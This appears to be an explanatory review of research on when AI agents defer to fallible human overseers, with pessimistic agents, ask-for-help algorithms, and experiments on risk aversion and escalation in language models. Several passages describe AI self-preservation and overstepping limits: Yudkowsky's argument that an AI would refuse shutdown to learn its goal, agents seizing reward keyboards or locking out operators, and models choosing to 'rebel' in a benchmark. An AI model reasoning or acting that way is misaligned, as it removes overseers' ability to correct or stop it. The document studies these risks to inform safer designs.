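| 98% | all three | usual hotel | 0.2 | 25% |

A higher β lowers Y but does nothing to X, so a more pessimistic Rob asks more often.

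### Why this agent asks

This result comes partly from the designers' choice to make the agent more pessimistic about its own policy than about the mentor's. The rule judges the agent's policy by its worst case and the mentor's by a random draw from everything the agent considers possible.

The asymmetry is clearest if Alice would book the usual hotel, just as Rob plans to. At β = 98%, Rob values its own booking at 0.2, because it assumes the hotel has got worse. But 97% of the time it draws a world in which the same booking by Alice is worth 0.6. It therefore asks her about 19% of the time, although her answer can't change which hotel they use. Rob would never ask if it used the worst case for both bookings, which would make them worth 0.2 each, or if it used the average for both.

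Under this rule, small doubts about the mentor also make the agent only slightly less likely to ask. If Rob thinks there is a 1% chance that Alice would choose terribly, its chance of asking falls by about a hundredth. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a maxmin agent that can't rule out an overseer who errs half the time never strictly prefers to defer. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids that result because it isn't pessimistic about the mentor.

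The same rule makes Rob ask less over time. Suppose Rob books the usual hotel several times and it is as good as ever. The third model's probability drops below 2%, Rob stops counting it, and Y rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If Alice would have booked the usual hotel too, Rob no longer sees an advantage in asking. If she would have picked her favourite, Rob still asks about 5% of the time, and each answer teaches it more about what she likes, until its policy is as good as hers.

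Rob continues to avoid the new hotel, however. Nights at the usual hotel are no evidence about whether the other one's reviews are fake.

### Events that have never happened before

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's and the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds for any event that a program of limited complexity could recognise, even if the designers never thought of it.

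To illustrate the third result, suppose nobody has told the agent at the city's water plant that draining the reservoir is bad. Its list includes a twin of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until someone drains the reservoir and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two models while the reservoir stays full. If β is high enough for the agent to consider the twin, any plan to drain the reservoir has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value. If there is no such plan, Y is zero and the agent asks the mentor.

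The designers only need an upper limit on how complicated the disaster could be. That is much easier than listing the possible disasters, which plain maxmin would require.

The result implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not lock out the plant's operator if no agent has ever done so. Cohen and Hutter prove that such an unprecedented event is very unlikely even to look useful to the agent. They also give an informal argument about an agent whose operators reward it by typing a number into a computer. The agent might be uncertain whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or just on the number. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have a reason to seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would score this plan by the less favourable one, in which the operators are unhappy and the reward is low.

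The rule also changes what the agent does when every option could end in disaster. A plain maxmin agent at the water plant compared the harm from its own faulty objective with the harm an intruder could do, and took control if the intruder could do more. With rewards between 0 and 1, both disasters can score zero. If every plan scores zero under some model the agent counts, the agent asks the mentor instead of taking control. But the mentor could be the intruder, a case Cohen and Hutter don't consider.

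The protection is also limited to events that follow immediately from the agent's action. "An action that will probably drain the reservoir within a year" is a different event and may be too complicated for the theorem to cover. The protection ends once the mentor has caused the event, so if an operator drains the reservoir for repairs, the theorem no longer covers draining it. It also applies to good events as well as bad ones, because the agent can't tell an unprecedented success from an unprecedented disaster.

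As β approaches 100%, the agent becomes almost certain never to do anything its mentor would never do, but it can still choose better than she does among the things she might do. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. For any β, the agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time.

### How much pessimism is enough?

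The probability that the agent respects a particular precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the disaster's twin model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999999%.

The requirement becomes less extreme if the mentor picks every action for a while first. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of one in a thousand and its twin is a thousand times less likely. If the evidence from this period raises the true model's probability to 50%, the twin's rises to one in 2,000, and a β of 99.9995% is enough.

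Cohen and Hutter suggest that an agent acts on a pattern in its environment roughly when its confidence in the pattern is above β. At β = 99%, they think the agent could beat a human mentor, because people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. At β = 99.9995%, though, the agent would need odds of about 200,000 to 1 before it relied on a pattern. Cohen has acknowledged that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for designers to be confident it was safe. Such an agent might ask the mentor about nearly everything for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

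These figures come from a lower bound, so a less pessimistic agent might also be safe in practice. Nobody can test this by running the full agent, because computing its probabilities is intractable for all but very simple lists of models.

The proofs also assume that the true world is on the agent's list and that the mentor's true policy is on a similar list of mentor-models. In theory, designers can satisfy the first condition by including every world that a computer could simulate. A practical agent would have a much shorter list, and if the truth were missing, its twin could be missing too. So the agent is cautious about ambiguity over which listed model is right, but its guarantees don't cover misspecification, where the true model isn't on the list.

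### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without assigning probabilities to world-models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied an agent that asks when its situation is unlike any it has seen before.

At each step, their agent faces a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that can't be repaired. If the chances in three steps are 99%, 100% and 98%, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 × 1 × 0.98, or about 97%. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

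To learn from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it to similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that if the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. They call this local generalisation. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably still good for a 3.1 mm spot.

Even with this assumption, they prove that if the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

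The proof places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into many sections. Each section has its own safe action, and an answer about one section gives no information about the next. Suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections, with L = 1, and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of them, which leads to around 450,000 mistaken steps. Each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding it.

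The agent would be safe in this example if it asked once in every section, but it doesn't know how finely the safe actions vary. As long as its questions become a shrinking share of all steps, there is a harder problem with more sections than it has questions.

The result changes if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Suppose it belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The formal condition is a limit on how many unrelated patterns of answers the class can produce. An agent that has seen enough of the mentor's answers can then predict most of the rest, and Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this in two ways:

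- It keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and uses random check-ins with her to reduce the weight of policies that predicted the wrong answer. It then proposes an action from a policy chosen according to these weights.
- Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none close enough, it asks.

The first part keeps the number of mistakes small, and the second limits the harm from each one. With both parts, regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows.

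Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one doesn't compare its own prospects with the mentor's when deciding whether to ask, and its uncertainty about rewards plays no role. It doesn't need the true world to be on a list of models, but it does need the mentor's policy to be in the class that its designers chose, which is a version of the same assumption. The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, because an agent that matches a reckless mentor has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that designers who lack an almost always safe mentor should perhaps avoid the application.

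### When mistakes can't be undone

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment that never resets, where one action can make better states permanently unreachable.

They illustrate the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without further information, no learning method can tell which is which, and trying one to find out may be an irreversible mistake. A mentor can tell the agent which one she would take.

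Irreversible mistakes also affect how to compare the agent with its mentor. One method compares the agent's performance with how well the mentor would do from the agent's present position. An agent that has already ruined its prospects then looks as good as the mentor, who could do no better from there. Cohen and Hutter's long-run performance result uses this kind of comparison. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state and let each follow their own path, so the agent's regret includes everything it loses by ending up in a worse state.

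They prove that, under the same kinds of assumptions, the average regret per step and the rate of asking still approach zero. The agent can do worse than the mentor either by reaching worse states or by acting worse in the states it reaches. The proof treats reaching states that the mentor would have avoided as a kind of catastrophe. The earlier method does not need to observe the risks, so it already limits every kind of catastrophe that fits the assumptions, including this one. The same agent therefore gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

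How long the asking lasts depends on how complicated the agent's situations are. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the total number of steps. Leaving out constants, an agent taking a million steps would ask on about 3% of them if n is 1, 53% if n is 10, and 93% if n is 100. So for an agent in a complicated environment, the guarantee that asking fades may have little effect over any realistic lifetime. The bound also grows with the range of situations the agent meets, so an agent that constantly enters new territory may go on asking.

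Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and researchers don't know how to build one. The agent would need to ask fewer questions if it started with a set of recorded examples.

### Fear that depends on how well the models fit

In these designs, asking fades because the agent learns, while its attitude to error stays fixed. Lanzani lets the attitude change too. His agent uses average robust control, which averages the multiplier scores of the listed models, but it recalculates θ from its record of past outcomes:

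1/θ = (average misfit per observation)/c

The misfit is the logarithm of how many times more likely the record is under the best model from a much broader set than under the agent's best listed model. The designer chooses the constant c. The worse the listed models fit the record, the lower θ is and the more cautious the agent becomes.

Suppose Rob trusts model A, which predicts that Alice will like 90% of its bookings, and c is 1. If she liked 80 of the last 100, the misfit is 0.044 per booking and θ is about 22.5. If she liked 90, the misfit is zero and θ is infinite.

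Lanzani shows why an agent might want such a rule. A bettor considers two models of a coin, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with 40%, when the true chance is 60%. Each bet wins or loses 1. As evidence accumulates, an ordinary Bayesian becomes sure of the 40% model, because it is the closer of the two, and bets on tails. It then loses an average of 0.2 per toss forever, although it could have stayed out. Lanzani's agent notices that even its best model fits badly, and it stops betting if c is below 0.2.

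In the long run, the agent's rule depends on whether one of its models is right. If one is, the fear disappears and the agent ends up maximising expected utility. If none is, the result depends on how severely the agent judges the misfit. Lanzani's agents have no overseer, so the last column of this table is an inference from the off-switch game:

| How the agent judges misfit | Long-run rule if every model is wrong | Likely effect on asking a fallible overseer |
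|---|---|---|
| Too leniently | Expected utility, using the closest models | It may stop asking, even though its models are wrong |
| In proportion, as in the formula | Robust control, with θ set by the misfit | It may go on asking for as long as the misfit lasts |
| Too severely | Maxmin over nearly everything its models allow | It switches off, if that is safe |

For the middle row, suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 3% of the time. After she has liked 80 of 100 bookings, Rob's θ is 22.5 and it accepts an error rate of up to 3.7% from her, so it asks her. After she has liked 90, Rob has no fear of misspecification and accepts at most 1.2%, so it books without asking. Alice is equally reliable in both cases, and Rob stops consulting her because its own model has done well.

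This seems reasonable if the model is right, but a good record only shows that the model fits the situations Rob has been in. Even when Lanzani's agent has a correct model of the results of the actions it takes, it may be wrong about actions it never takes. An agent that settles into acting alone could therefore predict its own results perfectly and still be wrong about what its overseer would have told it.

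An agent with this rule may also never settle on one action. Lanzani's example is a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive policy. Its models describe the conservative policy accurately but leave out that the aggressive one makes inflation more variable. While the bank is conservative, its predictions succeed, so it worries less that its models are wrong and becomes aggressive. Inflation then varies in ways the models can't explain, and the bank turns conservative again. The switches happen at random times, but Lanzani can calculate the share of time the bank spends on each policy in the long run.

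An agent might alternate in the same way between asking for help and acting alone. While the overseer screens out the strange cases, the agent's predictions come true and it grows confident enough to stop asking. Once it acts alone, it meets cases that its models don't explain and starts asking again. This self-correction could be useful when mistakes are small. In the irreversible environments that Plaut and colleagues study, the first bad result might be a catastrophe, and asking for help afterwards wouldn't undo it.

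### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that deference based on uncertainty is bound to run out. If an agent defers only because the overseer knows something it doesn't, it can learn what she knows and then has no further reason to defer. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The hotel example shows the first part of the argument. Suppose Rob expects the booking to be worth 10 on average and becomes more certain about this as it learns:

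| Rob's range for U | G | L | Advantage of deferring | Highest error rate Rob accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 30.8% |
| -5 to 25 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.8% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If Rob has learned correctly, the loss of deference does no harm, because the booking is good for Alice. But suppose the hotel has a problem that Rob's way of learning can't detect, and the booking is worth -30. At first Rob would have asked, and Alice would have refused. By the last row, Rob has no reason to ask, and if Alice objects, it will ignore her if there is any chance she is mistaken.

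The second part of the argument concerns an agent that can foresee all this. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is meant to pursue human preferences but has a flawed method for inferring them. It thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes to switch it off, so the AI rules out blue paperclips.

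If the AI has to guess between the other two, it will be right half the time. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want. That may achieve, say, 60% of what the AI is aiming for, which is better than guessing. With many more possibilities, even a much smaller overlap between what people want and what the AI is aiming for would be enough. This is the usual argument for expecting the AI to accept shutdown.

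Yudkowsky argues that the AI has another option. It can refuse to be switched off, find out which of its remaining theories about its goal is correct, and then pursue that goal with nearly complete success. The AI judges this better than either guessing or shutting down. It can work this out while it is still uncertain, so what it expects to learn later gives it a reason to resist now.

Making the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve wouldn't prevent this, because it would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI defers because it expects people's behaviour to reflect its true goal. If it can't learn anything about the goal from their behaviour, it has no reason to think that letting them decide will serve that goal. Changing the AI's learning method later doesn't avoid the problem either, since an AI would resist a new method that led to different conclusions, just as an AI with a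 fixed goal would resist a new goal.

Astral Codex Ten reports three replies from Russell, whose research group developed the approach that Yudkowsky criticises. Yudkowsky had doubted that designers know how to make an AI pursue hidden human preferences. Russell answered that this applies at most to systems based purely on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Yudkowsky conceded that designers can train systems to pursue clear goals in artificial settings such as games, but said they cannot train them to pursue particular things in the world beyond their sensors.

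Russell's second reply was that a method for learning human values is real progress, because the method is far easier to write down than the values themselves. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that this might help build an AI that people would never need to switch off. But he denied that it would make a defective AI easier to switch off, since such an AI would still do best by its own standards if it learned all it could from people and then acted alone.

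Russell's third reply was that the AI would accept shutdown after all, for the reasons given in the original off-switch work. He said the AI starts with a weak prior over human preferences and converges only gradually.

The disagreement depends largely on that prior. If it gives some probability to people's true preferences, and the AI learns correctly, the AI will eventually be right about what they want, and its refusal to shut down would then serve them. Some researchers therefore see fully updated deference as a problem of misspecification rather than learning. If the prior leaves out the true preferences, no evidence can add them, and the AI becomes confident in the wrong goal, like the bettor with two wrong models of a coin. Carey's robot with a sign error failed for a similar reason.

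This reply identifies the source of the problem but doesn't solve it, because nobody knows how to write a prior that reliably leads to human preferences. Uncertainty may still protect people for a time, since an AI that is far from fully updated has much to learn from them. How long this protection lasts depends on how fast the AI learns, and it could be brief for a very capable AI.

Lanzani's rule would slow the loss of deference in some cases, because an agent whose models fit badly doesn't become fully confident in the best of them. But the rule responds only to errors that affect the agent's predictions. An AI with the wrong goal could still correctly predict everything people do, including their attempts to switch it off, and so find no misfit in its models.

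Cohen and Hutter's agent offers a different kind of protection, although they don't present it as an answer to Yudkowsky. It too asks for help less and less as it learns, but it stays uncertain about actions that nobody has tried, because only trying them could resolve the uncertainty. If no agent has ever disabled the off switch, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave it alone even when it hardly ever asks for advice. It still has no reason to welcome being switched off, since its rewards would end. If it could avoid shutdown by some familiar means, such as talking its operators out of it, the theorem would not rule that out.

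## What have experiments with learned agents shown?

Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's full agent, but researchers have built a simpler learner that plans for the worst case. They have also trained language models to be cautious, tested how the models react to unknown odds, and measured when the models hand a decision to a person.

### A learner that plans for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, the framework in which an agent keeps track of the value of branches it has ruled out, was mostly theory until recently. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version that learns from rewards. Their agent averages over its hypotheses where it has probabilities for them. Otherwise, it keeps them as a list and scores each action by the hypothesis under which that action does worst.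 When the list had only one member, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent, which is a useful check on the program.

The first test of ambiguity was a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers and wins either 1 or nothing. The agent knew only that the chance of winning was between 30% and 70% on the first lever and between 40% and 80% on the second, and that both chances could change before every pull. It always pulled the second lever, because the worst-case chance of winning was 40% there and 30% on the first.

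Regret here is the reward an agent misses by not making the best choice. This agent pulled the second arm, so it could miss at most 0.3 per pull, if the first arm yielded 0.7 and the second 0.4. The comparison agents were Bayesians, each certain of one extreme combination of odds. One that chose the first arm could miss up to 0.5 per pull, by getting 0.3 instead of 0.8. This is a weak comparison because, as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would also have pulled the second arm.

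In their second test, the agent could learn. One arm paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The worst-case learner assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesians did:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
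|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case learner | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case learner | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. On those assumptions, each pull of that arm loses 9.6 on average, which implies that in risky worlds the worst-case learner typically pulled it once and the Bayesian with the wrong prior about 64 times. A Bayesian with the right prior did as well as the worst-case learner, so the worst-case rule helped only when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong.

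In safe worlds the same caution reduced the agent's reward. A regret of 39.6 means the agent gave up 0.4 on 99 of its 100 pulls. It learned which arm was better but avoided it because that arm might have a trap. It could only have learned that the arm was safe by pulling it many times. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Plaut and colleagues' agent can ask a mentor in such cases, but this learner has no mentor.

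The learner chose the safe arm, as the theory predicts for a maxmin agent. Choosing that arm is similar to switching off when switching off is harmless, but the experiment can't show whether such an agent would defer. The problems are also stateless, meaning a pull never changes the agent's situation, so the agent couldn't disable an off switch even if the game had one.

This version handles only small sets of hypotheses, and computing time may limit its use on larger ones. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies games in which each hypothesis describes only part of the world and an opponent determines the rest. It compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the opponent will do. By that standard, the agent in the first test has no regret, because nobody could guarantee more than 0.4 per pull.

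They proved that for one class of these games, in which rewards and constraints are linear, a learner can run in polynomial time while its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, regret per round would fall from 1/100 after 10,000 rounds to 1/1,000 after a million. But several slightly broader classes are NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve them in general unless P = NP. Agents for richer settings will probably need approximations, which may not keep these guarantees.

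### Training language models to be risk-averse

Forethought's proposal to pay risk-averse AIs for cooperating depends on whether developers can train AIs to be risk-averse. Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, whereas an AI that considers rebelling faces enormous stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion trained on small gambles carries over to enormous stakes in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*.

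Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. The correct answers came from the utility function in Forethought's main example, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. They then tested the model on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The options included "cooperate", which offered a higher chance of a smaller payment, and "rebel", which offered a lower chance of a vast one.

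| Training method | Share of "cooperate" choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 39% |

They found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, a Gemma model and a Llama model. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different rates for the first three methods (65%, 67% and 46%). It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. Even the best models chose to rebel about a third of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion does not yet carry over consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

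The answers may also overstate how well a model has learned the utility function. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, reproduce a question from the same benchmark in which the model has $70,000:

| Option | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing $70,000 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 86% | $28,000 | 14% | $14,280 |
| Rebel | 78% | $890,000 | 22% | $678,800 |

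With α = 0.01, the two prizes are worth almost the same, so only the chance of losing matters. A model could therefore answer correctly by always choosing the option less likely to lose. The benchmark has separate questions on which that shortcut is too cautious.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a broader disposition. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four newer Qwen and Gemma models to behave as though they had just read one. The training situations were open-ended and never used the benchmark's menu of options with numerical odds. When the researchers changed the format of the test, for instance by replacing the odds with words such as "likely", the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. But on Gemma, the older methods did as well or better.

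As a side effect, the training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Their answers to questions about survival changed in different directions, so these results give no evidence that risk aversion by itself makes a model more willing to be switched off.

These studies are about risk aversion, which is different from ambiguity aversion. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. An expected-utility agent with α = 0.01 values the bet at $38 if it knows that half the balls are red. It also values the bet at $38 if it doesn't know the proportion but considers red and black equally likely. A risk-neutral maxmin agent values the bet at $50 if it knows that half the balls are red, but at only $25 if it thinks the proportion could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. So teaching a model to dislike gambles doesn't determine how it will treat an overseer whose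 error rate it doesn't know.

### Do language models avoid unknown odds?

Some models seem to avoid ambiguity but not risk. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several open models a choice between two urns. In one version, the first urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the second held 50 balls in an unspecified mix, and drawing red from either won $30. Most models chose the first urn almost every time, far more consistently than people usually do. But when the odds of a gamble were known, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on took the gamble almost exactly when its expected value was higher than that of the sure alternative.

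This is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it looks. The bets won only if a red ball was drawn, so a model that estimated fewer red balls in the second urn would choose the first even if it were not averse to ambiguity. Offering a bet on black as well would rule out this explanation. The two bets were also otherwise equal, so even a tiny preference for the known urn could produce nearly unanimous choices. Tak and colleagues did not measure how much payoff their models would give up to avoid the unknown urn, whereas Aydogan and colleagues measured this with students.

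Attitudes to ambiguity also varied between models and within a single model. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly chose based on the order of the options, and Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic. When the researchers added a signal for sadness to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, it chose the known urn less often, but when they told it to act sad, it chose that urn slightly more often.

Other studies give only indirect evidence about ambiguity. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. Those trained to reason came close to maximising expected payoff, and chose similarly whether they read the odds or saw a history of outcomes. A history leaves some doubt about the odds, so this is weak evidence against strong ambiguity aversion. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) included Ellsberg's question among six tests of preferences for models from 2023 and 2024.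 Across all six, the larger and newer models tended to depart from expected utility in the ways people do. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2. Designers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will come closer to maximising expected utility.

Attitudes to ordinary risk are unstable too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found some risk aversion in all twelve models tested on a portfolio task, but the models' preferences changed with the prompt. A model's response to a bet on an urn may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat a person.

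### When do language models hand over a decision?

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models cases with recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model usually saw a hint about how accurate a prediction would be. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a human.

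If asking always loses a fixed amount, a model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (loss from asking)/(loss from an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 75%. The researchers first gave the models no such ratio and estimated the threshold each one seemed to use:

| Model | Accuracy below which it usually hands over | How many times worse than asking an error would have to be |
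|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite ratio |

The last threshold comes from a fitted line and implies that Llama would usually hand over even a prediction that was certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less willing to ask.

A model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether it would hand over a decision. Without the hint, the models behaved as though their average accuracy was between 76% and 97%, when it was between 75% and 80%. They were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. But Mixtral 8x7B, whose behavior implied the highest accuracy, was also among the models most likely to hand over.

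Some models made better decisions about handing over when they were told how bad an error was and allowed to reason at length. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%. Letting it reason at length made no difference by itself, but the two together raised the share to 79%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's share from 65% to 87%.

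Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected loss step by step raised its score to nearly 100%, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. Without a hint about how reliable its predictions were, the model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. So a model can learn to apply the rule when given the odds, but it still has trouble judging its own reliability.

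In this experiment the human is right by definition, so the models never have to weigh their own errors against hers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that when an expert can also be wrong, the agent should hand over only if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose an agent errs 20% of the time, an expert errs 15% of the time, and asking is a tenth as bad as an error. If an error counts as a loss of 1, acting has an expected loss of 0.20 and asking has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the agent should act.

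Some systems use a simpler trigger. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes a step to a larger one whenever its measured uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. The larger model can be wrong, but the handover is automatic, so the design doesn't test whether the small model would choose to act alone.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests an ambiguity-averse agent that can bypass an overseer who can be wrong, and no other published experiment appears to do so. The simulations in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* include an overseer who can be wrong and robots that can bypass her, but those robots maximise expected utility.

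The hotel example suggests how to run such a test on a language model. The experimenter would describe the booking and Alice's record, and vary only which odds the model knows. Model A gives the booking a value between -10 and 90, and model B between -40 and 60. The decision rules predict these choices:

| What the agent knows about the hotel | What it knows about Alice's error rate | Expected-utility agent | Maxmin agent |
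|---|---|---|---|
| Model B is right | 20% | asks | asks |
| Model B is right | between zero and 40% | asks | books |
| A and B are equally likely | 20% | books | books |
| A or B is right, odds unknown | 20% | books | asks |

The expected-utility agent in this table treats unknown odds as even and makes the same choices whether or not the odds are known. The maxmin agent changes its choice in both pairs, in opposite directions. If the models that Tak and colleagues tested treat uncertainty about people as they seem to treat uncertainty about urns, they would consult an Alice who is known to be wrong a fifth of the time, but might bypass an Alice whose error rate is unknown.
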